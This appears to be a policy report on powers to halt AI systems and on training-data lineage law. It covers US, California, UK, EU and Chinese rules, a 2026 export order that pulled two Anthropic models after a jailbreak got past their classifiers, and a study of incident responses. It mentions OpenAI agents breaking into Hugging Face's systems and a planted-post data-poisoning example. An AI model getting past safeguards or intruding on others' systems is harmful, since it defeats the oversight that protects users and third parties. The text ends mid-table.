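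California's November 2026 recommendations would let the state order an AI system to stop in an emergency. They would also require verified risk-containment protocols, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026), so officials would have some assurance that a company could carry out an order.

On 7 December, California lawmakers introduced a package of bills that would, among other things, ensure emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026). One of them, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would let the Governor's Office of Emergency Services limit the deployment of frontier models (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). This power could stop a company from releasing a model more widely, but it might not let officials shut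 down one that people already use. The legislature will begin considering the bills in January.

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the government shut down AI systems or whole data centres. TechRound reports that the trigger would be a "catastrophic risk" to essential services, national security or human life. Data centre operators would have to take part in emergency exercises and have the technical means to obey a shutdown order. They would receive notice where possible and could challenge the order in the High Court. They would need monitoring and safeguards before resuming operations.

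The amendment would apply to the computers on which AI runs. Perez found that no AI instrument in force does this. It could help if a developer refused to act, or if the operator of a stolen model was anonymous. But a data centre may also host a hospital's records or a bank's payments, so closing one could harm many people who have nothing to do with the AI system. Eleven MPs backed the amendment, but the government had not accepted it as of May 2026. In July, Perez still counted Britain among the countries without a binding AI statute.

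### Whether officials would misuse the power

A government could use a stop power to punish a company that had criticised it, or to help a competitor. Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, warned that the AI Kill Switch Act would let the government shut down AI "on a whim". Officials could also make an honest mistake, particularly if they had only a few hours to interpret evidence that the developer understood better.

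TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) points out that a shutdown could also suddenly disrupt businesses that depend on the system and have no substitute ready. Foreign governments have a similar concern about American models. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on American technology.

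The Secretary would have to identify a covered incident, respond proportionately, report to Congress and defend the order in court, so "on a whim" overstates the case. The government has also shown that it can restrict models without such a law. It did not publish the June directive or state its legal basis. A statute with clear conditions would be an improvement if officials used it. But the AI Kill Switch Act does not make its procedure the only permissible one, so an official who disliked its conditions could still use export controls.

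Published criteria would make it harder to invent a reason for an order. The bill lists its triggers, but it defines loss of control too broadly for them to constrain the Secretary much. If nearly every developer has a covered incident each week, the Secretary can choose which company to act against. The power over individual accounts raises a similar concern. Companies would have to be able to suspend any account that the Secretary identified as posing a risk of breaking the law or the terms of service, and after a covered incident the Secretary could order them to do it. The proportionality requirement should prevent an official from using an unrelated incident to silence a critic, but a narrower definition of loss of control would offer better protection than an argument in court afterwards.

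Perez would reserve emergency orders for serious, imminent harm, and require each order to include reasons and identify the activity to stop. Some reasons would have to stay secret, for instance if they revealed how to get past a safeguard. The bill exempts companies' non-public information from disclosure laws, so the public might learn little about why an order was issued. Publishing a summary and giving the full reasons to the court and Congress would protect the sensitive details while letting the public see some of the reasoning.

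**Time limits** are meant to keep orders from outlasting the emergency. An order under the bill would have no expiry date, so the company would have to persuade someone to lift it. Perez would have orders lapse after a short period unless officials showed again that they were necessary. With a seven-day limit, officials who had acted on a false alarm would have to find new evidence within a week or let the system restart. Renewal could become routine, so someone other than the official who issued the order should approve any extension beyond the first period.

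The bill is strongest on **fast review**, but the Secretary who issued the order also conducts the first review. Suspending every order during an appeal would let a dangerous system keep running, so it would be better to leave the order in place and give the court a few days to rule. Only the company can use the bill's appeal procedure, whereas Perez wants affected parties in general to have access to prompt review. Under Perez's approach, a hospital that depended on the model could ask for an exception even if the developer chose not to appeal.

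The bill has no provision for compensation. A mistaken 30-day shutdown would cost a company with $10 billion in annual revenue about $820 million, before counting its customers' losses. Paying for every shutdown would be unwise, because it would use public money to reward companies for releasing dangerous systems, and officials might hesitate to act for fear of the expense. Compensation could instead be limited to orders that a court found had no reasonable basis when issued. The government would then owe nothing for an honest mistake based on good evidence, though blameless customers would still bear a loss.

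These safeguards all deal with orders that officials should not have issued. An official could also protect a favoured company by never issuing an order, and the bill says only that the Secretary "may" act. Courts are usually reluctant to review a decision not to enforce a law. Congress could require the Secretary to explain in writing why a reported incident did not lead to an order, at least when people had died. That would add some paperwork, but without a written explanation there may be no record to challenge.

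## AI systems that have been stopped, and what happened

Few laws provide for halting an AI system, but officials and companies have halted some anyway. In June 2026 the U.S. Commerce Department used an export rule to force two Anthropic models offline. A month later, Hugging Face used its own defences to stop an intrusion by OpenAI's agents. California has the most practice at halting AI systems, because it can take robotaxis off the road by suspending their permits.

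### Three days on the market

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, went to a small group of organisations for use in cyber defence. Fable 5 was released to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests. According to Perez, the classifiers sent questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

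Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the release several times and officials had not objected. But relations were already tense. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for an earlier Mythos model. Anthropic then told the administration it had added about 50 more, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China.

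Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, set off the crisis after its researchers found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. Officials spent hours the next morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to Axios, an Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without details. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

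### Why a ban on foreigners shut out everyone

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic, "until further notice", to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter did not order a shutdown. U.S. export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. The licence requirement therefore covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees.

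American citizens and lawful residents could legally have kept using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. *How the world's top AI models were revived* (Axios, 2026) cites a U.S. official who said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night after realising that the models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

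The withdrawal also affected companies with no foreign staff. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to look for Fable 5 inside their sales tools, coding software and automated workflows, especially where a product switched to the newest model automatically. Some customers might not have known they depended on it.

The legal basis was doubtful. Commerce had sent an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for something that didn't previously require one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce regularly sends such letters about chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but had never sent one this broad. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. One of the rules cited in the letter concerns military intelligence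 in certain countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered foreigners from every country.

It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions from 2009 to 2014 in which Commerce said that remote access to software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked the power to control it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a possible defence of treating access as an export, which is that a foreign laboratory could ask a model enough questions to train a copy of it, a risk Anthropic itself has warned about. The essay finds this argument weak because the rules do not count potential access to a technology,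 by itself, as a release of that technology.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. The case therefore ended without a ruling on whether Commerce may send such a letter, and Commerce could send a similar one to another developer.

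### How serious the weakness was

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the government's side. According to the summary in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), he said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable, that Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the export order was a last resort. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that officials would not have acted if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

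Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique was essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. At the end of the month, the company reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every other model Anthropic tested could do this too, including its own less capable Haiku 4.5.

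Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report when Anthropic shared it, said the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but its claim is specific enough for others with the report to check. The government did not publish comparable tests. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export bureau, told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of Commerce (S&P Global, 2026).

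The disagreement was partly about what justifies a restriction. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two approaches. A government can ask whether a model gives attackers something they could not get elsewhere, or it can act whenever a model has a dangerous ability, even if other models have it too. Anthropic's tests are strong evidence under the first approach but nearly irrelevant under the second. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they fell short of Mythos. This suggests that officials were judging what the model could do without its safeguards more than the particular bypass Amazon had found.

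Officials had reason to be cautious, because nobody can take back a dangerous ability once it has spread, and waiting for proof of harm may mean acting too late. But a rule that any jailbreak justifies a withdrawal would keep every advanced model off the market, because experts know of no way to prevent all jailbreaks. Officials needed a way to measure how serious a jailbreak was, and neither the government nor the industry had agreed on one. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily someone could find the technique.

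### The return in stages

Anthropic's engineers reached Washington within two days, but by Tuesday, 16 June, the talks had stalled. A U.S. official told Axios that CAISI and the National Security Agency had decided the company's first changes were not good enough. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

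| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A small group of partners |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | More than 100 approved U.S. companies and agencies |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved U.S. organisations, with talks continuing about other partners |

The model with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if officials mainly worried about who might misuse it, because they could check a list of 100 organisations but not the whole public. But in the letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

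Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Commerce may reimpose the controls if the company breaks these promises or circumstances change.

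Perez points out that the models' return followed a sensible order, though no law required one. Anthropic withdrew the models and repaired the fault, the government checked the repair, and access came back in stages. But the repair addressed only one known jailbreak technique, so it does not show that the next jailbreak will be harmless.

### No criteria, hearing or path to restart

On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked what evidence Commerce had relied on, whether it had judged other models by the same standard, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when to restore access. A published procedure would have answered most of these questions before the order went out.

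Without published criteria, other developers could not tell whether their next model would also be stopped. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the administration's framework for sharing models before release. The framework is officially voluntary, but a company that expects an export ban for declining to take part may feel it has little choice.

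Anthropic spoke to officials before and after the letter, but these talks were not a hearing. The company said it had received only verbal evidence, and nobody independent of the dispute weighed the two accounts. Kessler said the order also did not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, although they review licence applications. In an emergency, a hearing may have to wait until after the shutdown, but Fable 5 was offline for almost 19 days, long enough to hold one.

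Commerce also hurt customers by not saying what repair would be enough for Fable 5 to restart. A business using the model could not judge whether to wait a few days or rebuild its product around another one. Officials could have kept the details of the jailbreak secret and still set a date for a decision and named the tests the repaired model had to pass.

The letter had the great advantage of speed, taking the models offline in under five hours, while public rulemaking usually takes months. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as officials believed, this could have prevented serious harm. Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power, but complained that the order came without the kind of process Amodei had proposed in an essay that month. He had argued that officials should be able to block a model if an outside assessment found its risks unacceptable, with protection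 against political favouritism.

### Hugging Face and the unknown intruder

In July, Hugging Face had to stop a break-in without knowing whose system was responsible. Its security team and AI agents noticed and ended the intrusion, but OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the source until four days later.

Hugging Face could protect its own computers, but it could not switch off agents running on someone else's. During those four days, it also did not know whom to contact. OpenAI could have halted the agents, but it first had to learn that they were responsible. An official with the power to issue a stop order would not have known whom to send it to either.

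When OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, the first account described a single system that had gone astray. Reports on 26 August, including one by outside investigators, established that hundreds of agents had taken part. Members of Congress had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, so they wrote it without knowing how many agents were involved.

### Suspending a robotaxi's permit

The system for stopping driverless cars is more settled. A company needs a permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles to test them on public roads without a driver or to offer them to the public. The department can suspend that permit, as it did with the robotaxi company Pony.ai in 2021.

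The best-known case is Cruise, then owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, which is normally the safe thing to do after a crash, and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October, the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information.

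The suspension had no end date, but the department told Cruise what it had to do to apply to have its permits reinstated. Cruise could also keep testing in California with a human safety driver. Two days after the suspension, it paused its driverless cars in the rest of the country. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had regained the permits.

California imposed a narrower restriction on Waymo on 11 November 2026, barring its driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a stretch closed for construction, Fortune reported. One had also tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide. Its cars kept running on city streets, where the fault had not appeared. A full ban might have led to more deaths, since Waymo's cars were involved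 in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to the company's own analysis.

Permits solve several of the problems in the Anthropic case. The regulator knows which company to contact, and the company knows which permission it may lose and can apply to get it back. The regulator can also limit the halt to freeways or to cars without a safety driver. But the system depends on honest information from the company, and Cruise's permits stayed valid for 22 days after the crash. A state permit also covers only that state's roads, so the companies themselves had to extend both halts nationwide. Copying this system for AI models would mean licensing them.

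### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Famous cases cannot show how often AI systems are stopped, so Perez examined the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms maintained by a non-profit. The May 2026 version, which predates the Anthropic withdrawal and the break-in at Hugging Face, held 1,480 incidents. Perez set aside 80 to develop the method and removed 187 others in which AI was only incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

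In 972 of these cases, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Of the 241 stops, 76 were withdrawals by the companies themselves, 58 were ordered by agencies or other executive authorities, 41 were ordered by courts, and 34 were cut-offs by platforms or cloud providers. The other 32 were technical cut-offs that worked inside the system in real time, which is what most people imagine when they hear "kill switch".

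The study counts only interruptions, not apologies, later patches, lawsuits or the withdrawal of a system after the harm is complete. This rule is hard to apply consistently. In 2016 a security robot in a California shopping mall ran into a small child and then continued its patrol. The mall docked its robots within days, but Perez does not count this as a stop. Perez does count Uber's suspension of driverless testing after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. The 80% figure would be lower under a broader definition.

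*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) took a broader view, classifying the reported responses in 6,893 entries from three collections of incidents. Depending on the collection, 77% to 81% of the entries contained at least one response from a group that includes restrictions, legal action, financial measures and denials. The researchers did not check whether anyone carried out these responses or whether they worked. The two studies are consistent if organisations usually respond to an incident in some way but seldom interrupt the system while it is causing harm.

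Perez also asked whether someone could have stopped the other 972 systems. In 340 cases, a means of stopping the system was available but nobody used it. In the remaining 632, a stop was possible in principle. For 506 of these, the technology existed but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to require a stop. For the other 126, someone would first have had to build the technology.

| Type of harm or system | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
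|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Harm to society | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Harm from information | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| System that only gives an output | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| System that assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agent that acts with little supervision | 5 | 30 | 14% |

American courts could have stopped using COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, at any time, but no institution had the authority and responsibility to review and suspend it. A Tesla that drove under a white lorry in 2016 lacked the necessary technology, as its cameras failed to distinguish the lorry from the bright sky.

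For 30 of the 35 agents in the table, a law that only let officials order a halt would have done little, because developers would first have had to build a way to stop them. But the study covers 120 incidents with agents. In 38 of them something stopped the agent, and in another 47 a means of stopping it was available but nobody used it. The evidence on missing technology is also thin for the office assistants and coding agents that companies now use, since only 6 of the 30 agents that lacked it were software agents, while 15 were vehicles and 8 were robots.

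### How far to trust the count

Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each coded all 1,400 incidents without seeing the other's answers. Perez then settled their disagreements personally or by rules fixed in advance. Using the models made it possible to cover the whole database, and each decision has a written reason that others can check.

The models agreed on what had stopped the system, if anything, in 80% of the retained incidents, and on whether a stop was feasible in 60%. Because about four in five incidents had no stop, two coders who answered the first question at random in the study's proportions would agree about 65% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

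Both models can make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. Perez re-examined 24 incidents on which the models had agreed and changed 5. These were chosen for being difficult and serious, so the error rate across the whole database is probably lower. The main result is still fairly robust. Among the 677 incidents that the models coded identically and that needed no correction, 83% had no stop.

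A bigger problem is that the database contains only publicly reported incidents. If a company notices a fault and quietly switches off the system before anyone is hurt, the case will probably never appear. So the finding that 80% of reported incidents had no stop does not mean that 80% of dangerous systems keep running.

The split between legal gaps (missing authority) and technical gaps (missing technology) depends heavily on one classification rule. Perez classified deepfakes and other AI-generated content that spreads through platforms as a legal gap, reasoning that the main thing missing was a duty to remove it. This could equally count as a technical gap, because no one can reliably screen such content before it spreads. The rule appears among both models' stated reasons in 249 of the 506 legal cases. Counting all 249 as technical would lower the legal share from 80% to 41%, and excluding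 them would lower it to 67%.

Other cases were also ambiguous, such as when a company could switch off its own chatbot but no law required it to. A coder could record either that a stop was available but unused, or that the authority to compel one was missing. The models' labels differed on this distinction in 273 of the 972 incidents without a stop. Perez counted these cases as having an available but unused stop unless another rule applied, which worked against the study's own argument. The evidence that reported harms usually continue without being stopped is therefore much stronger than the evidence about what was missing in those cases.

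## How data lineage is recorded and what the law requires

When a fault comes from training data, someone has to find every model that used the data. A company with detailed lineage records can do this in minutes, but most laws require only a summary of the training data.

### Building a lineage record

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose chatbot on two datasets. One contains 10 million posts that the company copied from 400 internet forums in March 2026. The other is an encyclopedia of 200,000 articles licensed from a publisher. The company then makes two fine-tuned versions, which are copies of the chatbot trained further for a particular job. It trains the first, a customer-service assistant, on a third dataset of 50,000 emails from an online shop. It trains the second, a homework helper, on the same encyclopedia it used for the original chatbot.

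The company first records where each dataset came from and the terms for using it. For a forum post, this means the web address, the date and any rules the forum had published about automated copying. For the encyclopedia, it means the contract, and for the emails, the permission of the shop and its customers. This is best recorded during collection, because websites disappear and few people remember years later what a supplier promised.

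The company also logs what it does to the data. Its filter deletes 3 million forum posts as spam or duplicates, so the log should include the filter's version and settings, and ideally a list of the deleted posts. Employees label each email as a question, a complaint or an order, and the log should include the instructions they follow. The log should also show how the company mixes the datasets. After filtering, the encyclopedia makes up less than 3% of the items, but the company uses each article five times in training, which raises the encyclopedia's share to 12.5%.

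Datasets change, so a file name does not reliably identify a particular version. The company therefore computes a cryptographic hash of each version, a short string of characters that depends on everything in the file. Changing a single comma produces a completely different hash, and it is practically impossible to make a different file with the same hash. An auditor can recompute the hash to confirm that the stored dataset is the one in the record.

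A matching hash does not prove that the rest of the record is true. If the company had written "licensed" next to a folder of pirated books, the hash would still match. The company could also alter a dataset and replace its hash, unless it had already given someone else a copy of the original hash.

Finally, the company links these records. The entry for the training run lists the code version, the settings, and the hashes of the data and the finished weights. The entry for each fine-tuned version lists the hashes of the original chatbot and the additional data.

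### Standard formats for lineage

W3C's *PROV-DM*, a standard from the organisation that also sets standards for the web, offers a common vocabulary for such records. Entities are things, such as datasets and models. Activities are processes that use or produce entities, such as filtering and training. Agents are the people or organisations responsible. In these terms, a simplified record for the chatbot looks like this:

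| Entity | Activity that produced it | What went into it | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum dataset | Copying | Posts from 400 forums | Data team |
| Encyclopedia dataset | Delivery under a licence | The publisher's articles | Publisher |
| Email dataset | Export and labelling | The shop's emails | Shop and labelling staff |
| Filtered training set | Filtering and mixing | Forum and encyclopedia datasets | Data team |
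| Chatbot | Training | Filtered training set | Model team |
| Customer-service assistant | Fine-tuning | Chatbot and email dataset | Product team |
| Homework helper | Fine-tuning | Chatbot and encyclopedia dataset | Product team |

The PROV standard dates from 2013 and was not designed for AI. Dublin Core, an organisation that maintains standards for describing data, lists genomics and journalism among the fields that can use it. PROV leaves the level of detail to the user, so a record that traced a model back only to "web data" could still follow the standard.

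Two other kinds of document contain part of the same information. A datasheet describes one dataset, including why someone collected it, who labelled it and what it is unsuitable for. It usually does not list the models later trained on it. An "AI bill of materials" lists the components of a finished system, such as models, datasets and software libraries. The bill for the customer-service assistant might list only the chatbot and the emails, so a reader would need the chatbot's own bill to learn about the forum posts.

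### Which models a bad dataset reaches

To find the affected models, the company starts at the faulty entry and follows the links forward.

| What proves faulty | Chatbot | Customer-service assistant | Homework helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum dataset | Affected | Affected through the chatbot | Affected through the chatbot |
| Encyclopedia dataset | Affected | Affected through the chatbot | Affected directly and through the chatbot |
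| Email dataset | Not affected | Affected | Not affected |
| Filter | Affected | Affected through the chatbot | Affected through the chatbot |

Suppose the shop's customers never agreed to the use of their emails. Only the customer-service assistant used them, so the company can withdraw it, go back to the original chatbot and fine-tune it again on other data. The problem is much worse if the publisher had no right to license the encyclopedia, because all three models used it. A clean replacement would mean retraining the chatbot and then repeating both rounds of fine-tuning.

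Keeping a record of each item is useful when data has been poisoned, meaning that someone has planted it to change a model's behaviour. Suppose a fraudster wrote 600 forum posts recommending a fake investment site. If the log lists every deleted post, the company can see that its filter removed 570 of them as spam and that the other 30 went into training. If the company recorded only whole datasets, it would know that its three models had used the forum data, but not whether any of the planted posts had passed the filter. Even the detailed log cannot show whether 30 posts were enough to change the models' answers.

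If the company had no right to copy the forums, the number of posts left after filtering matters less, because copying the posts may have been unlawful even if the filter later deleted them. The log should therefore include data that the company collected but never used.

### European rules for high-risk systems

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have suitable practices for managing their training, validation and testing data. These practices must cover the data's origin, how the provider collected it, and steps such as labelling and cleaning. The technical documentation must describe the datasets, including where they came from and how the provider selected them. The provider must keep this documentation for ten years. It is not public, but market surveillance authorities can demand it and the datasets. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide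 turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act is the closest European rule to a lineage requirement, but it covers one system at a time. The provider of a hospital triage system would have to explain where its patient records came from. It would not have to hash each version of the records or list the other models that used them. The European Commission has proposed postponing the high-risk duties, including Article 10.

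### The EU's public summary

The developer of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content, even if the model is open-source. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. The summary covers every stage of training, but the level of detail required depends on the kind of data.

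| Kind of data | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name and a link, if the dataset is more than 3% of all the public data of its type (such as text or images) used in training; a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether there is any, and its type |
| Other private datasets | The names of the main ones if they are already publicly known; otherwise a general description |
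| Data copied from websites | The programs that copied it, the dates, a description, and the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content |
| Users' data | Whether the developer used any, and which services it came from |
| AI-generated data | The names of the general-purpose models that produced it, if they are on the market; some information about other models |

If each of the 400 forums has its own domain, the chatbot's developer has to name the 40 largest. A small company would have to name only 20. If the fraudster wrote on the 200th largest forum, the summary would not name that forum. It would also not name the encyclopedia's publisher, because the developer only has to give the type of licensed data.

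The summary is just as vague about quantities. The developer chooses one of three size ranges for its text, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), a 10,000-fold difference. The developer does not have to say how it mixed the datasets.

The rules are stronger on the links between models. If another company modifies a general-purpose model enough to count as the provider of a new one, it must name the original in its summary and link to the original's summary if one is available. A reader can therefore follow a chain of models, although each summary still leaves out most of the data.

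The template may also improve the records that developers keep privately. To find the top 10% of domains, a developer has to measure how much content came from each. The European Commission recommends that developers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they used content from a domain not on the list. Answering is voluntary, but a developer would need a record of every domain to do it.

The maximum fine is again €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the rule since August 2026 and can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly. It will not check whether a developer used any particular work, so a false summary may go unnoticed unless someone complains. Article 53 of the Act also requires fuller technical documentation, which the AI Office can request, but exempts open-source models that pose no systemic risk.

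Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the EU market before August 2025. If they cannot find some of the information, or finding it would be a disproportionate burden, they can explain the gap instead. This is a reasonable concession to companies that did not keep records, and it shows how hard it is to reconstruct lineage after training.

### California's twelve topics

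California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data since January 2026. The law covers systems released since 2022, including free ones, and applies to developers of any size (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). A developer must also publish a summary when it substantially modifies a system, for instance by fine-tuning it.

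The law lists twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the data contains copyrighted or personal information, how the developer cleaned the data, and when it was collected. The developer can give the number of data points as a range. It does not have to list individual works or keep a record linking each version of the data to a model.

Popular AI reports that OpenAI's disclosure groups the data for its systems into broad sources, such as public material, partner data and user information. If one forum or archive proved unlawful, a reader could not tell from this disclosure which models had been trained on that source.

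AB 2013 has no penalty of its own. A legislative analysis identified California's Unfair Competition Law as the likely way to enforce it. That law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, but it is unclear what would count as one violation. If each missing summary counted as one, the fine would be trivial for a large developer.

In December 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company argues that the law unconstitutionally forces it to speak, takes its property by making it reveal trade secrets, and is too vague. It says even a partial list of its sources could show rivals which data to collect.

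California replies that the summaries are ordinary facts about a product. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta compares them to other commercial information that helps consumers choose between products. The state also says that xAI has not identified any specific trade secret that it would have to publish.

District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law on 4 March 2026, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The company appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November but had not ruled by 28 November. One of the judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The question was fair, because the district court described a summary "addressing, but not limited to," the twelve topics, as quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026).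 For now, developers have to publish their summaries.

California's best defence against xAI's trade-secret argument is that the state wants only general descriptions. But general descriptions cannot identify the models affected by a bad dataset, which limits the law's usefulness for tracing faults. A rule requiring companies to give detailed records to a regulator in confidence would avoid much of this conflict, though a company could still object to the risk of a leak.

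For now, a copyright owner may have to sue to learn more, and suing does not always settle which works were used. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that Meta identified only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period that it had used to train its AI. A federal judge called the idea that there were no others "rather fanciful".

### China's label on every sample

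China's 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI give regulators, but not the public, a right to information about training data. Under Article 19, providers must explain the source, scale and type of their training data and their labelling rules when regulators require it, according to the English text from CYRILLA, a database of internet law.

An earlier draft of China's interim rules on generative AI would have held providers responsible for the legitimacy of their data sources, but the final version dropped that wording (Library of Congress, 2023). It also dropped fines for disobeying an order to correct a violation, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *China's Cyberspace Administration Releases "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative AI* (2023). Authorities can still punish providers under other laws and can suspend a service.

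A national standard that took effect in November 2025 is far more detailed. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standards* (2025) says developers should attach source information to every data sample. For a web page, this is the page's address, and for AI-generated text, it includes the version of the model that generated it. In the chatbot example, each of the 10 million forum posts would have its own label.

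Under a draft of this standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), an inspector could check the labels by comparing a sample of the developer's data with the web addresses in the record. The draft also calls for records of how developers collect, process and use data, so that others can trace the main operations. However, it does not specifically require developers to list the versions of the data behind each model, which a forward search needs to link data to models.

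*GB/T 45652-2025* (2025) is only a recommended standard, according to its catalogue entry, so it has no penalty of its own. Developers may still have a reason to follow it. A companion standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), is meant to support the government's filing and registration of AI services that can influence public opinion. Under it, developers should not use commercial data unless the seller can vouch for its source and provide supporting documents. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the companion standard, doubts that its stricter measures can be enforced while Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

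Detailed lineage records can also aid censorship. Under the companion standard, developers should reject a source if more than 5% of a random sample is "illegal and unhealthy" information. The draft's list of risky content starts with violations of "socialist core values". The same labels that help a developer remove child abuse images would help it remove political criticism. The labels for users' data also include the user's identification number, so a leak could reveal who wrote what.

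### How far each rule goes

Officials may be able to trace a fault to its source using Article 10 documentation or China's sample labels. The public summaries are much less useful for this. None of the rules in the table specifically requires a complete chain of records from each source to every model derivative.

| Rule | Level of detail | Who sees it | Penalty | Could it show which models used a bad dataset? |
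|---|---|---|---|---|
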